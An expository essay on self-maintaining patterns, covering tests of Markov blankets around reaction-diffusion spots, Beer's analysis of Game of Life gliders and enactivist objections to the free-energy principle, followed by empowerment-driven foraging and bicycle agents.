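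$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D_u\nabla^2 u - uv^2 + F(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = D_v\nabla^2 v + uv^2 - (F+k)\,v.$$

The terms with $\nabla^2$ describe diffusion, which is twice as fast for U as for V. The feed rate $F$ is 0.018 and the decay rate $k$ is 0.055.

At these settings, the activator would die out if someone stirred the mixture. In a uniform mixture with a constant amount of V, production has to equal loss for both chemicals, which requires

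$$u(1-u) = \frac{(F+k)^2}{F} \approx 0.296.$$

But $u(1-u)$ is never more than 0.25, so no such mixture exists. The activator can last only if it is unevenly distributed, as it is in a spot. There it multiplies in the middle and diffuses towards the edge, where it is too dilute to multiply as fast as it decays. U diffuses in from outside. A molecule of V lasts about 14 time units on average. Spots that die without dividing have a median life of 555, so a typical one replaces its activator about forty times.

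*Complex Patterns in a Simple System* (Pearson 2008, first published in 1993) explains why spots divide and die. A spot depends on the difference in concentration between itself and its surroundings. When a spot grows past a critical size, this gradient can no longer sustain its centre, which decays and leaves two spots. If too many spots crowd together, the gradient becomes too weak for all of them and they collapse almost at once, leaving a hole. Spots at the edge of the hole then multiply and fill it.

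Spots compete because each one uses up the substrate around it. In *Motility at the origin of life*, Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013) used a simulated pipette to add and remove food near a spot. The spot drifted towards added food and away from places where food was removed. This drift is a by-product of the spot's growth, as its activator grew faster on the side where food was added. They argue that a spot produces itself, even though it has no membrane and its edge is fuzzy. As further evidence, they point out that a spot can survive in some conditions in which it could not have formed. They do not claim that spots are alive, and they note that living things, unlike spots, adaptively regulate how they maintain themselves.

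### Drawing a line around a spot

Since each spot has a fuzzy edge, Pearson had to decide where it ends. His program marks every place where V exceeds a threshold and finds the peaks of concentration. It then treats each peak as the bottom of a bowl, fills all the bowls with water at the same rate, and draws a boundary wherever the water from two bowls meets. Finally, it merges pieces that appear to belong to the same spot.

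He then measured the inside of each spot as the average concentration of V in its core, and the outside as the average concentration of V in a ring just beyond the boundary, about as wide as the spot's radius. He measured the blanket as the net flux, or flow by diffusion, of U and V across the boundary. One long run gave 96,315 observations of spots, and he repeated the main linear test on three further sets of runs, the largest with 566,689 observations.

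### Timescales and the direction of exchange

Pearson takes three conditions from Friston's 2013 paper. The blanket should change slowly compared with the states it separates, exchange across it should have a direction, and the inside and outside should be independent once the blanket is known.

The boundaries do move slowly, and a spot typically moves about 3 per cent of its radius in the time the background takes to recover from a disturbance. But the condition compares the blanket with the states on either side. The blanket's fluxes stay clearly correlated with their own earlier values for about 60 time units, compared with 48 for the inside and 62 for the outside. The blanket is therefore slower than the inside but not the outside, and Pearson leaves the strict version of the condition undecided.

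U flowed into the spots and V flowed out in all of the roughly 96,000 observations. This resembles the division into sensory and active states, but the program's definition of a spot made it almost inevitable. The program defines a spot as a region rich in V. Such regions are also poor in U, and diffusion runs from high concentration to low.

### Independence of inside and outside

Before conditioning, the inside and outside had a correlation of −0.24, so spots with more activator in the core tended to have less around them. Conditioning on flux weakened the correlation to −0.19. The squared correlation, which is the share of variance the two have in common, fell from about 5.8 to 3.6 per cent. In the four data sets, conditioning on flux removed about 38 to 40 per cent of the shared variance, whereas a true blanket would have removed all of it.

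Correlation detects only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent. The inside and outside shared 0.075 nats. Two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of −0.24 would share only about 0.03 nats, which suggests that much of the dependence is nonlinear. Conditioning on flux raised the mutual information by 73 per cent, to 0.130 nats, and it rose in all 20 random subsamples.

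*A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* (Varley, 2024) uses two fair dice to show how knowing a third quantity can link two others. One die reveals nothing about the other, so they share 0 bits. But if the sum is known to be 7 and the first die shows 3, the second must show 4. Six equally likely pairs add up to 7, so seeing one die supplies $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits about the other. If the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so seeing one adds no information. Averaged over all the sums, the dice share about 1.896 bits once the sum is known, although neither affects the other.

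Statisticians call a joint effect of two causes a collider, and conditioning on a collider generally makes its causes statistically dependent. Knowing the difference between two dice links them as strongly as knowing their sum. Diffusive flux across a boundary is also a collider, because it depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. For a given flux, a change in concentration on one side must come with a change on the other.

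To test this explanation, Pearson conditioned instead on the concentrations of U and V at the boundary, which are states of the mixture rather than differences across it. This is the fairer test of the spots, since one should not expect conditioning on a joint effect to separate its causes, but the dependence fell only about a fifth from its original value, to 0.061 nats. Pearson still kept flux as his main blanket variable, because switching to whichever variable gave the best result would have meant fitting the blanket to the data.

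Pearson also tested more mundane explanations for the correlation. Controlling for crowding or for changes that affect the whole mixture at once made little difference. The correlation also remained when he compared each spot only with itself at other times, so it was not just a result of mixing different kinds of spot. However, when he also conditioned on the spot's size and elongation, the correlation changed sign, to +0.25. He attributes this to the overlap between size and flux, which share about 70 per cent of their variance, but it shows that the linear result depends heavily on the choice of conditioning variables.

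The nonlinear result was more robust. When he identified spots by a fixed threshold instead of the water-filling method, conditioning on flux again raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. Conditioning on flux reduced the dependence only for spots that had been touching and had to be separated, where the dependence was small and fell by more than half.

### A band that does screen

If a thin boundary does not separate the inside from the outside, a thicker one might. Pearson conditioned on flux together with averages of U and V in a band around the spot, and measured how much the inside still revealed about a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for "placebo" disks of matching size, placed where there was no spot. The spots have a radius of about 21 pixels, and the remaining dependence is in nats:

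| Width of band | No band, only flux | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Around placebo disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. A band about one radius thick leaves almost no dependence, so in this looser sense a spot does have a blanket. Some of the fall in dependence may be due to distance alone, because the ring moves outwards as the band widens. The linear dependence, measured by Pearson correlation, was already concentrated within about one radius of the boundary.

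The placebo disks matter more for self-maintenance. These empty patches of the mixture maintain nothing, but a thick band also screens them, and it can be thinner than the band a spot needs. Such screening is expected wherever influences spread by diffusion, and it does not distinguish a spot from its surroundings. The only difference is that the dependence extends about 8 pixels further around a spot. In this mixture, a pattern can maintain itself without a thin screening boundary.

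### Whose steady state?

The free-energy principle also requires the whole simulated surface to be in a steady state, but the surface has about two million variables, too many to check this directly. Pearson made slightly altered copies of the mixture at three widely separated times in one long run. Each time, the copies took between 3,300 and 3,600 steps to become as different as unrelated mixtures, which suggests that the mixture's general behaviour was not changing. The number of spots did not become independent until about step 4,800, but runs with a longer waiting period gave almost the same correlation between inside and outside.

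These checks apply to the mixture as a whole, not to individual spots. A spot lasts for several hundred time units and then dies or divides, while the population continues, so any steady state would belong to the population. Like the mayfly, a single spot fits the assumption only for a limited period.

### Three free energies

Although the thin boundary did not screen off the inside of a spot from the outside, Pearson asked whether he could still calculate a free energy for each spot. The simplest of the three quantities he considered measures how far a spot's profile of V departs from the average profile of all spots, which is not really a free energy. Averaged over 689 divisions, this measure roughly doubled as division approached and then fell by more than two thirds.

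To calculate the variational free energy, he treated the outside as the hidden cause and the fluxes as the sensations, and used the inside to predict the outside. The free energy typically exceeded the surprisal of a spot's flux, compared with the fluxes of other spots, by only 0.01 nats. It rose before division and fell afterwards, closely following the simpler measure. A high value means that a spot is unusual, which does not imply that it is in danger.

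Pearson could not define a thermodynamic version without changing the model, because the reaction that makes V runs only forwards and the usual formula for entropy production grows without limit as the backward rate approaches zero. He tracked the forward reaction rate instead. Its total over a spot rose and fell with the other two quantities, mostly because bigger spots react more, but its average per unit area did the opposite.

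The variational free energy behaved as Pearson had originally expected it to in an organism that performs inference. But the equations for U and V contain no beliefs, and he could calculate the same free energy whether or not the spots inferred anything, so its rising and falling at the right times is not evidence of inference.

### How far the result reaches

Pearson compared averages of the inside and outside, not complete descriptions of them. This does not undermine the finding of dependence, because averaging each side can hide a dependence but cannot create one, provided that the regions being averaged do not depend on the values inside them. But he also summarised the blanket with only two numbers, and a fuller description of the boundary might screen the inside from the outside better.

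He chose the partition in advance rather than searching for the one that screens best. Beck and Ramstead say that most work on the free-energy principle likewise assumes where the blanket is. Their algorithm for finding moving boundaries could be tried on the spots, but a boundary chosen because it screens would need the same comparison with placebo disks.

The test also concerns single moments. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, as Beck and Ramstead do, that independence can generally be expected only given the whole history of the sensory and active states. Pearson's result therefore counts more against the 2013 version of the principle than against the later version based on paths. A test over histories might well find a blanket around each spot. It would probably find one around each placebo disk too, since the argument requires only that the inside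 and outside not affect each other directly, which can be true of any region with a border around it.

The mixture has no random noise, although Friston's derivation assumes some. Pearson also studied only one setting of one model. He worked alone and used the language model Claude extensively to write code, run analyses and draft the text. He says he verified all the results, and he has published the code.

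### What empowerment would need

Empowerment requires neither a blanket nor a steady state, but someone has to specify which parts of the system are actions and which are sensors. A spot has no obvious candidates because, as Froese and colleagues point out, it is open to its surroundings throughout and has no separate surface for sensing and acting. It also has no alternatives to choose between, because the equations determine what happens next. If we count the outcomes that can follow from the present state of the mixture, we find only one, so the spot's empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

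In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) propose definitions of action and perception for patterns like these. The first step is to decide which patterns count as entities. An entity performs an action if a different entity could have occupied the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and turned out differently at the next moment. For example, two spots might have identical surroundings but different centres, so that one is about to split and the other is not. Each of an entity's perceptions is a set of all the surroundings that would have the same effect on what it becomes next.

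These definitions apply to systems with a finite number of states, so a modeller would have to round off the concentrations. Movement is a bigger problem, because a spot that drifts or grows changes which part of the surface it occupies, and Biehl and Polani have not yet worked out the probability formulas for actions of that kind.

Division is also a problem, because their definition of perception gives a unique answer only if no two entities in the same run share a past and then differ. If each daughter spot counts as a continuation of its mother, every division breaks this condition. A modeller could instead say that the mother ceases to exist when it divides. But Klyubin and colleagues treat a dead agent as having no empowerment, so a spot that had just reproduced would score the same as one that had starved.

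## A glider in the Game of Life: precariousness and the enactive objections

The chemical spots had fuzzy edges, so Pearson had to decide where each one ended before he could test anything. A glider is a much simpler self-maintaining pattern, and researchers can list every process in it. It occurs in the Game of Life, a grid world that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has studied gliders for two decades to define enactive ideas such as precariousness precisely. He is also one of the enactivists who object to merging their approach with the free-energy principle.

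### A pattern that rebuilds itself

Every cell of the grid is either live or dead. A dead cell becomes live at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. All cells update at once, and the rules are deterministic.

The glider has five live cells, marked O here:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
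. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

At each step two cells die and two others become live. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and to the right. By then each of the five original cells has died at least once, and only one of them is live again.

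The pattern is also easy to destroy. If someone switches off the right-hand cell of the bottom row at step 0, four live cells remain. At the next step there are three, then two, then none.

Beer first examined the glider in autopoietic terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats Conway's rules as a kind of physics that supports a simple chemistry, in which grid cells appear and disappear. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* concedes that such grids may seem far from biology, but defends them as toy models that build intuition about problems nobody can yet solve for living cells.

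### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish three kinds of precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are fixed by definition and which emerge, and therefore disintegrate without ongoing maintenance.

Systemic fragility is fragility of the whole, as when a damaged glider disappears although the grid and its rules remain. An individual can fall apart like this only if it emerges from underlying material to which it can return. The corridor agent did not emerge from anything, because we defined it as a thing with a position. It "died" on square 0 only in the sense that we had given it no way to leave.

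Froese and colleagues use "precarious" in roughly this systemic sense, for structures that are no longer maintained after a severe enough disruption. Their non-living example is a hurricane, which is sustained by a flow of energy and matter, unlike an inert object, which merely resists decay.

Processual fragility concerns the parts. A live cell on its own dies at the next step, so none of the processes that keep the glider's cells live could continue without the others. A stone arch has systemic but not processual fragility. It collapses if someone removes the keystone, but the stones are undamaged, as are the particles of Friston's ruined cluster.

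The third kind, thermodynamic fragility, is dependence on a supply of energy and matter. On a natural reading of Beer and Di Paolo's criterion, the glider lacks it. Conway's rules require no energy or matter to turn dead cells into live ones, so a glider in an empty grid travels forever. The chemical spots have this fragility, because they die out if the inflow of substrate stops.

The glider also survives any pause in the simulation. If someone stops the computer for a year and restarts it, the glider continues from the step it had reached, because its whole world stopped with it. The paused glider resembles Froese and Ziemke's robot, which is the same system whether it is on or off. But when a cell's metabolism stops, the chemistry that breaks down its proteins continues.

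A recent experiment tested something like processual fragility in a richer grid world. In growing neural cellular automata, every cell follows the same small neural network, trained so that the cells together grow and maintain a chosen shape. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) reports that the finished shape is never fully at rest, and that suppressing its small continual updates makes it worse at recovering from damage. The paper calls this an empirical analogue of precariousness. But slower or poorer repair is a weaker effect than the glider's collapse, and training had already built the shape into the rule.

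Not all enactivists see decay as the main source of precariousness. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, an article on the relation between mother and fetus, organisms are precarious mainly because self-production and self-distinction conflict. A cell would starve if it sealed itself off completely and dissolve if it let everything through, so it has to keep finding a balance. The glider has no such balance to find, because the game's rules determine what happens at its edge and it cannot open or close itself to its surroundings.

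### Where a glider's life ends

A modeller can set a viability boundary from outside, for example by deciding that a simulated cell dies when some chemical falls below a chosen level. *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life* points out that the observer then decides, even if only implicitly, what counts as viable. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, instead derived the glider's boundary from its own organisation. As far as they know, they were the first to do this for any emergent individual.

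Beer and colleagues start from processes, each of which takes the present states of a cell and its eight neighbours and gives the cell's next state. A process can produce a live cell, destroy one, keep a live cell live or keep a dead cell dead. Its result helps to determine which processes run at the next step. At the glider's edge, some neighbours belong to the surroundings, so the processes there are "partial processes", whose results depend on what those neighbours turn out to be.

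Tracing all these dependencies gives 352 processes joined by 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 depend on others but enable none, so by the definition of operational closure they are not part of the glider. They correspond to cells that the glider sheds as it moves. The analysis thus separates the glider from the cells it sheds without anyone having to specify its boundary.

An algorithm then fits the processes together and recovers the glider's shape from the dependencies alone. It finds sixteen arrangements because the glider has two forms, each with a mirror image, and all four of these shapes can face in four directions. Beer and colleagues can then work out which surroundings turn one arrangement into another and which destroy the glider. The result matches the one Beer obtained in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) by trying every possible disturbance.

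Whether a glider survives the next step depends on the two rings of cells around it. The outer ring matters because the glider moves into some of the inner ring's cells while the outer cells are affecting them. Together with the glider, the rings make 78 cells, which can be live or dead in $2^{78}$ combinations. About $1.44\times10^{17}$ of these combinations have a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in about $1.83\times10^{14}$ of those, or roughly one in 790. So although a glider can travel through an empty grid forever, it would almost certainly not survive one step if placed in random surroundings.

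Beer and colleagues define the viability boundary as the set of combinations in which the glider still exists but is about to perish. A glider that reaches this boundary never recovers. A system with an externally imposed boundary can sometimes reach it and recover, because the modeller chose the boundary separately from the equations that describe how the system changes.

These results raise a question about adaptivity, which Di Paolo described as distinguishing tendencies towards the viability boundary from tendencies away from it. Both rings determine whether the glider is about to die, but only the nearer one affects it directly. Beer and colleagues conclude that the glider cannot sense its viability boundary. They add that an adaptive system need not do so, because it may rely on a proxy, as an animal relies on hunger, though such behaviour may be more fragile.

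The glider has no proxy either. An encounter with other live cells can turn it without destroying it, but it is no more likely to turn away from danger than towards it. On Beer's account, the glider produces and bounds itself but does nothing to stay away from its limits. It therefore illustrates the gap Di Paolo found between autopoiesis and adaptivity.

The derivation still involves some choices by the observer. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the organisation as death. If they counted a glider that re-formed immediately afterwards as having survived, the boundary would move. They also do not yet know how to extend the method to continuous systems such as the chemical spots, where nobody can list the processes one by one.

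### Persistence without production

In 2013 Friston described the behaviour of his simulated soup as autopoietic. Others made larger claims in 2021. Tomasz Korbak wrote that the free-energy principle "subsumes autopoiesis", and Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues wrote that it in a sense absorbs the classical theory. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer answered in 2022 that such links tend to rest on misunderstandings of enactive concepts, as Bogotá recounts in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*.

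Friston based his claim on the fact that the cluster organises itself and keeps its structural integrity. The critics reply that a crystal does this too, although nothing in it keeps producing the crystal. This kind of integrity also concerns an organism's structure, in Maturana and Varela's sense, and not its organisation. Friston himself acknowledged that low entropy is not enough to distinguish a living thing from a petrified stone.

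The same point applies to something that moves, unlike the crystal, which hardly does anything. Suppose an animator programs a screen to show the glider's four shapes in turn, shifted by one cell after each round. On a 16-by-16 grid whose opposite edges join, the real glider and the animated one both pass through 64 arrangements before returning to their starting point. Each spends 1/64 of its time in every arrangement, so each arrangement has a surprisal of 6 bits. The two have identical long-run statistics, and neither set of probabilities ever changes.

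If someone switches off the same cell in a real glider and in an animation of one, the real glider vanishes within three steps, while the animation program draws the next frame as usual. This is because the real glider's cells enable one another, whereas the animation's cells depend on a program that does not depend on them.

The random disturbances that the free-energy principle assumes would reveal the difference even in the long-run statistics, as a defender could point out, but they would favour the animation. A single random change can destroy the real glider, while the animation always returns to its cycle. If self-maintenance is judged by staying in one's usual states, the animation would do better, even though it produces nothing.

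### Closure and blankets

Ramstead and colleagues called it "fairly straightforward" to show that a Markov blanket expresses operational closure in statistical form. The enactive critics reject this equivalence, because a blanket describes which variables carry information about which others once the states between them are known, while closure describes which processes would stop if others did.

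In the Game of Life, a blanket can easily exist without closure. Cells affect only their immediate neighbours, so a band two cells thick around any fixed patch of the grid separates the inside from the outside. If the inside and outside start out independent given the band, they remain independent given the band's whole history. The band's inner layer responds to the inside and its outer layer to the outside, much like active and sensory states. As with Pearson's placebo disks, all this is equally true of an empty patch.

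The critics also argue that closure does not require a blanket. Gravity, heat and radiation affect the inside of an organism without any boundary process mediating them, and a virus may get in before the organism responds. The organism can still keep its closure if it deals with the effects afterwards, for example by running a fever.

Some of the processes by which an organism distinguishes itself from its surroundings happen inside it, away from its edge. Many bacteria, for example, have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas, which attacks viral genes inside the cell. Even a membrane belongs to the closed network, since the cell's metabolism makes it, whereas the blanket in the free-energy formalism is assumed.

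This part of the objection depends on which variables the modeller chooses. A modeller could count any molecule that radiation can strike as a sensory state, even one deep inside the cell. That might preserve the blanket, but the blanket would no longer look much like a boundary. The critics accept that "internal" and "external" mean different things in the two theories, and they present this disagreement as a challenge that further work might resolve.

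Defenders could also say that a blanket only describes a boundary that other processes produce. On this view, metabolism builds the membrane, and the blanket summarises how the membrane channels influences between inside and outside. This is compatible with everything the enactivists say about closure. But defenders who take this view give up the claim that the principle absorbs autopoiesis, because something else would have to explain how the boundary comes to exist and why it lasts.

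### Steady states and histories

The critics regard a different conflict as a true incompatibility. The version of the principle that most of these writers rely on assumes a steady state, whereas enactivists hold that living things are historical. They mean that an organism's present state depends on its past, and also that its range of possible states changes during its life, because new variables, constraints and ways of interacting with the world appear and old ones disappear.

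One of the critics' arguments starts from adaptivity. An organism heading for its viability boundary has to change its own tendencies, for instance by altering how it is coupled to its surroundings. They infer that its dynamics also change, so it cannot remain in a steady state.

This argument alone is not conclusive, because what looks like a new law for one part of a system may be only a new state of the whole. A thermostat changes how a room's temperature develops each time it turns on the heating, yet the room and the thermostat together can follow one fixed law and settle into a steady state. The same may be true of a bacterium that changes how it swims as sugar runs short.

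The critics have a stronger case when the old list of variables no longer describes the system. A caterpillar has no wings, so its steady state can't assign a probability to wing position, which the butterfly's flight depends on. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested in 2017 that the whole life cycle might be the strategy that keeps free energy low. That could work for a sequence that every member of the species goes through, but the critics doubt that it works for people, who learn entirely new activities, such as driving or a trade.

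A defender might instead assume a steady state only between such changes. But then the principle would not apply during the changes, and the critics ask what triggers them and what regulates the organism while they last. They compare this to a theory that assumes a flat Earth. The assumption works well enough over short distances, but the theory gives no way to determine where the assumption fails.

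In *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave writes that an organism's apparently unchanging structures direct its flows of energy and also depend on those flows (the passage is read aloud on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*). The equation $\dot z = f(z)+\omega$ has no such dependence in the law itself, because the modeller fixes the function $f$ from the outset. By Beer and Di Paolo's criterion, whatever $f$ represents is therefore hardwired and cannot disintegrate for lack of maintenance.

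The glider has no history in this strong sense either. It may be turned many times, but its sixteen possible arrangements stay the same. If historical change is essential to life and mind, as the critics believe, then a pattern can be operationally closed and systemically fragile and still lack something essential.

### What an encounter means to an organism

Enactivists connect these properties to sense-making, the activity through which things come to matter to an organism. Bogotá gives Varela's example of a bacterium swimming towards glucose. Glucose exists independently of the bacterium, but is food only for an organism that can metabolise it. Because the bacterium is precarious, encountering glucose is good for it in a way that nothing is good for a crystal.

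An agent and its surroundings always affect each other, but on this view agency also requires the ability to adjust how the two interact. The bacterium does this when it changes direction as the sugar thins out.

The critics think free-energy models tend to reduce the world to a source of information. A glass of water informs the body that its thirst is over, but the body also absorbs the water. Weightlessness makes an astronaut's bones less dense without first sending a signal that they should become so.

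What counts as doing something well also depends partly on the world. By working with clay, a potter learns which differences in its feel matter, differences that a beginner cannot yet notice. The critics argue that a model that starts with its relevant signals and preferences already in place leaves out this learning, which an account of sense-making should explain.

This objection counts against some models more than others. An active inference agent can learn new hidden causes and change its preferences, so it is not limited to the signals its designer thought important. But it is difficult to say why one change in its preferences should be better for the agent than another. For a precarious organism, the explanation can refer to the processes that would fail. An agent without such processes needs another standard, such as a further objective from its designer.

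### Using enactive ideas to narrow the principle

Kirchhoff and Froese (2017), in *Where There is Life There is Mind*, had already worried that the free-energy principle covers too much. On one reading, which they associate with Hohwy, minds process representations with content, and only some living things have the neural machinery for this. On a broader reading, anything that keeps its variables within limits, including synchronised pendulum clocks, predicts its own future states and so has at least a rudimentary mind.

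Kirchhoff and Froese reject both readings. They keep the idea that simple organisms minimise free energy without representing anything, but add autopoiesis and adaptivity as conditions for life and mind. In 2021, Kirchhoff and Thomas van Es tried to express precarious closure within the free-energy framework, so that the framework could distinguish an organism from a pebble.

Adding these conditions solves the problem of the clocks. The animated glider fails closure, the real glider meets closure but fails adaptivity, and a bacterium meets both. If free-energy minimisation can describe all three, it does not distinguish between them, and the distinctions come from the added conditions. Free-energy minimisation may still be useful for modelling how the bacterium regulates itself.

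Julian Kiverstein made the stronger claim in 2020 that the free-energy principle explains how living systems might sustain their closure under precarious conditions. This is plausible for an organism whose most probable states are those in which its metabolism runs, because staying in those states keeps the metabolism going. But those states are probable partly because of the metabolism. Staying in probable states is not enough to sustain closure, since a corpse can do that too.

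Bogotá offers a more cautious defence. He thinks researchers can use the principle to model the dynamics of systems that enactivists have identified as autopoietic, without needing it to define life or mind. He also thinks it is a misreading to say that the principle requires organisms to be stationary. The path-based version does not assume steady-state probabilities. It describes a system's internal and active states as following the most probable paths given the dynamics inside and outside the system, and these paths can lead to states the system has never been in.

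This answers the objection that probabilities in a living system must be allowed to change. It answers the caterpillar objection less well, because a path is still defined over variables that someone listed in advance. Beck and Ramstead's moving blankets help with part of that problem by allowing matter to join or leave the organism, but they do not explain how a new kind of variable, such as a wing position, becomes relevant.

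Dropping the steady-state assumption also makes it harder to derive autopoiesis from the free-energy principle, because Friston's argument for self-maintenance depended on that assumption.

### What empowerment registers

Guckelsberger and Salge hoped that empowerment could stand in for an agent's organisation, so we can ask which of the three fragilities it would detect. Empowerment depends only on the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions. If these probabilities are the same for two machines, so is their empowerment, even if the machines work differently inside.

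Empowerment can detect thermodynamic fragility, but only shortly before the agent runs out of energy. Suppose the corridor agent on square 2 has a battery that loses one unit at every step, and that it cannot move once the battery is empty. With a horizon of two steps, its empowerment is 2.32 bits whether it has two units left or two thousand. With one unit left, it can move only once, which gives it three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits. With none left, its empowerment is zero. With a longer horizon, empowerment would start to fall earlier.

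Empowerment does not measure processual fragility as such. Imagine two robots that move and sense in the same way. One has gears that would last a century on a shelf, and the other has gears that crumble within a week unless its other parts keep renewing them. As long as both robots work reliably over the next hour, they have the same empowerment over that hour, but only the second comes close to what enactivists mean by a precarious network.

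Systemic fragility is harder to assess, because the formula requires actions and sensors even after the agent has gone. Klyubin and colleagues dealt with this by stipulating that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. In the Game of Life, this would not follow from the rules, because the cells that made up a glider remain after it disintegrates.

We can treat one cell as the actuator and a dead cell next to it as the sensor. If exactly two of the sensor's other neighbours are live, setting the actuator to live gives the sensor three live neighbours, so the sensor becomes live at the next step. If we set the actuator to dead, the sensor stays dead. The actuator therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, whether it belongs to a glider or to the debris of a destroyed one.

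This example also shows that empowerment depends heavily on the choice of actuators and sensors. Beer and colleagues could exclude the glider's waste because the waste processes enable no other process in the network. The formula for empowerment provides no such test, so someone has to decide what the agent is before calculating its empowerment.

A note on LocalCharts, a website for research notes, rejects the obvious approach of splitting the Game of Life into two interacting machines, one for the glider and one for its environment. One problem is that the glider moves, so the cells that belong to it change from step to step. Another is that the machine representing the glider would have to go on existing after the glider was destroyed.

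Enactive modellers try to avoid specifying an agent in advance. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) describes their task as designing environments in which a body can form from low-level elements and maintain itself when disturbed. A researcher could calculate such a body's empowerment once it had formed, but would first need another method to find the body.

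Guckelsberger and Salge called empowerment intrinsic, but the glider's viability boundary is intrinsic in a stricter sense, because Beer and colleagues derived it from the processes that constitute the glider. A boundary at zero empowerment depends on an observer's choice of actuators, sensors and horizon, so different choices can give the same robot different boundaries.

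## Foragers and falling blocks: do agents with only one of these objectives survive?

Spots and gliders persist without an objective. Researchers have built agents whose only objective is high empowerment or low surprise, and placed them in worlds where they can starve, fall over or lose a game. In the corridor, influence and survival did not go together. But the corridor had no food to run out of, no gravity and no other agents, and any of these could strengthen or weaken the link between influence and survival.

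### Three foragers and one store of food

In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) simulated three agents that shared one store of food. At each turn an agent either eats or idles. A meal takes two units from the store, which holds at most twelve and may regrow a little every turn. An agent misses a meal if it idles or finds too little food. A satisfied agent that misses a meal becomes in need, and an agent in need that misses a meal dies, so an agent can survive on one meal every second round. Each agent senses its own condition and the level of the store, but not the other agents.

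All three start in need and take turns for eight rounds. An agent that tossed a coin at every turn would have a 13 per cent chance of surviving all eight rounds, even if the food never ran out.

Guckelsberger and Polani measure scarcity by comparing the food available over the eight rounds with the 48 units that three agents would eat if they never skipped a meal. If the store supplies all 48 units, scarcity is 0. If it starts full and regrows by one unit per turn, it supplies 36 units and scarcity is 0.25. If it starts full and never regrows, scarcity is 0.75.

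Each agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment, over a horizon of one to ten rounds. To predict the level of the store, it has to assume how often the other two eat. Some agents start by assuming that the others are greedy and eat at every turn. The rest start by assuming that the others are thrifty and eat at random, half the time. The agents slowly correct these assumptions when the store differs from their predictions.

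The agents always chose to eat when food was plentiful, they assumed their companions were greedy, and they looked ahead more than one round. An agent in need ate because idling would kill it and leave it with no empowerment. A satisfied agent ate because idling would let the food store fill towards its limit, and it could reach more distinct levels from a nearly empty store. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimates the others' appetite may find nothing left to eat.

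At a scarcity of 0.25 the preference reversed, because the store no longer refilled fast enough and a full one now gave access to more outcomes than an empty one. Agents that assumed their companions would be thrifty ate while food was plentiful and began to save when the store ran low. Those with longer horizons began saving earlier. The agents' objective had no term for hunger or thrift.

The worst failures came at a scarcity of 0.75. Suppose an agent in need finds six units of food, looks one round ahead and assumes greedy companions. If it eats, it expects the others to finish the remaining four units, after which it will go hungry whatever it does, so its empowerment is then zero. If it idles, it dies, and its empowerment is also zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between eating and dying at once, although a meal would keep it alive for at least two rounds. Guckelsberger and Polani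 describe such behaviour as suicidal.

Looking further ahead made this worse. When the horizon grew from four rounds to six, the empowerment of the best state fell from 1.81 bits to 0.64 under the thrifty assumption. With greedy companions, it fell from 1 bit to zero, so every living state tied with death and the agent had no reason to prefer life. In the corridor, a longer horizon had only made the living squares tie with one another. Like the agent with greedy companions, a robot that expected a permanent shutdown within its horizon, whatever it did, would have no reason to look after itself before then.

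Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations of survival. Over all eight rounds, survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, where the store starts with two units and at least one agent must starve. What agents assumed about their companions made little difference over eight rounds, but it mattered over the first four. Twelve units without regrowth provide six meals, or two for each agent, which last exactly four rounds if everyone eats every second turn. Agents that assumed thrifty companions all survived these four rounds, even with a horizon of one. Because each agent assumed that the others would leave some food, it predicted a future it could still influence, and by eating sparingly it helped to make the assumption true.

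Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that the horizon should match how long an agent can survive. A designer would rarely know this time in advance, and an agent with too short a horizon overlooks any food beyond it.

### Staying upright

The foragers could count their options exactly, but Jung and colleagues had already tried empowerment on simulated machines that move continuously, where small errors build up. In one task, a bicycle rolls forward at constant speed while the controller shifts the rider's weight or turns the handlebars. If the bicycle tilts by more than 12 degrees, it has fallen and no action has any effect after that, so its empowerment is zero.

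The controller compared 125 sequences of actions at each decision and chose the action that led to the highest empowerment. It kept the bicycle up for the full 20 seconds in a wide range of cases with starting tilts of up to 10 degrees. In many of the others, the bicycle was already falling too fast for any controller to save it. The controller prevented one avoidable fall when Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment more accurately.

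This is good evidence that empowerment can keep an agent away from a permanent failure that is not specified in its objective. However, the modellers chose to make the fall permanent. A rider who could remount within the horizon would keep some empowerment, as the corridor agent does after a short stop.

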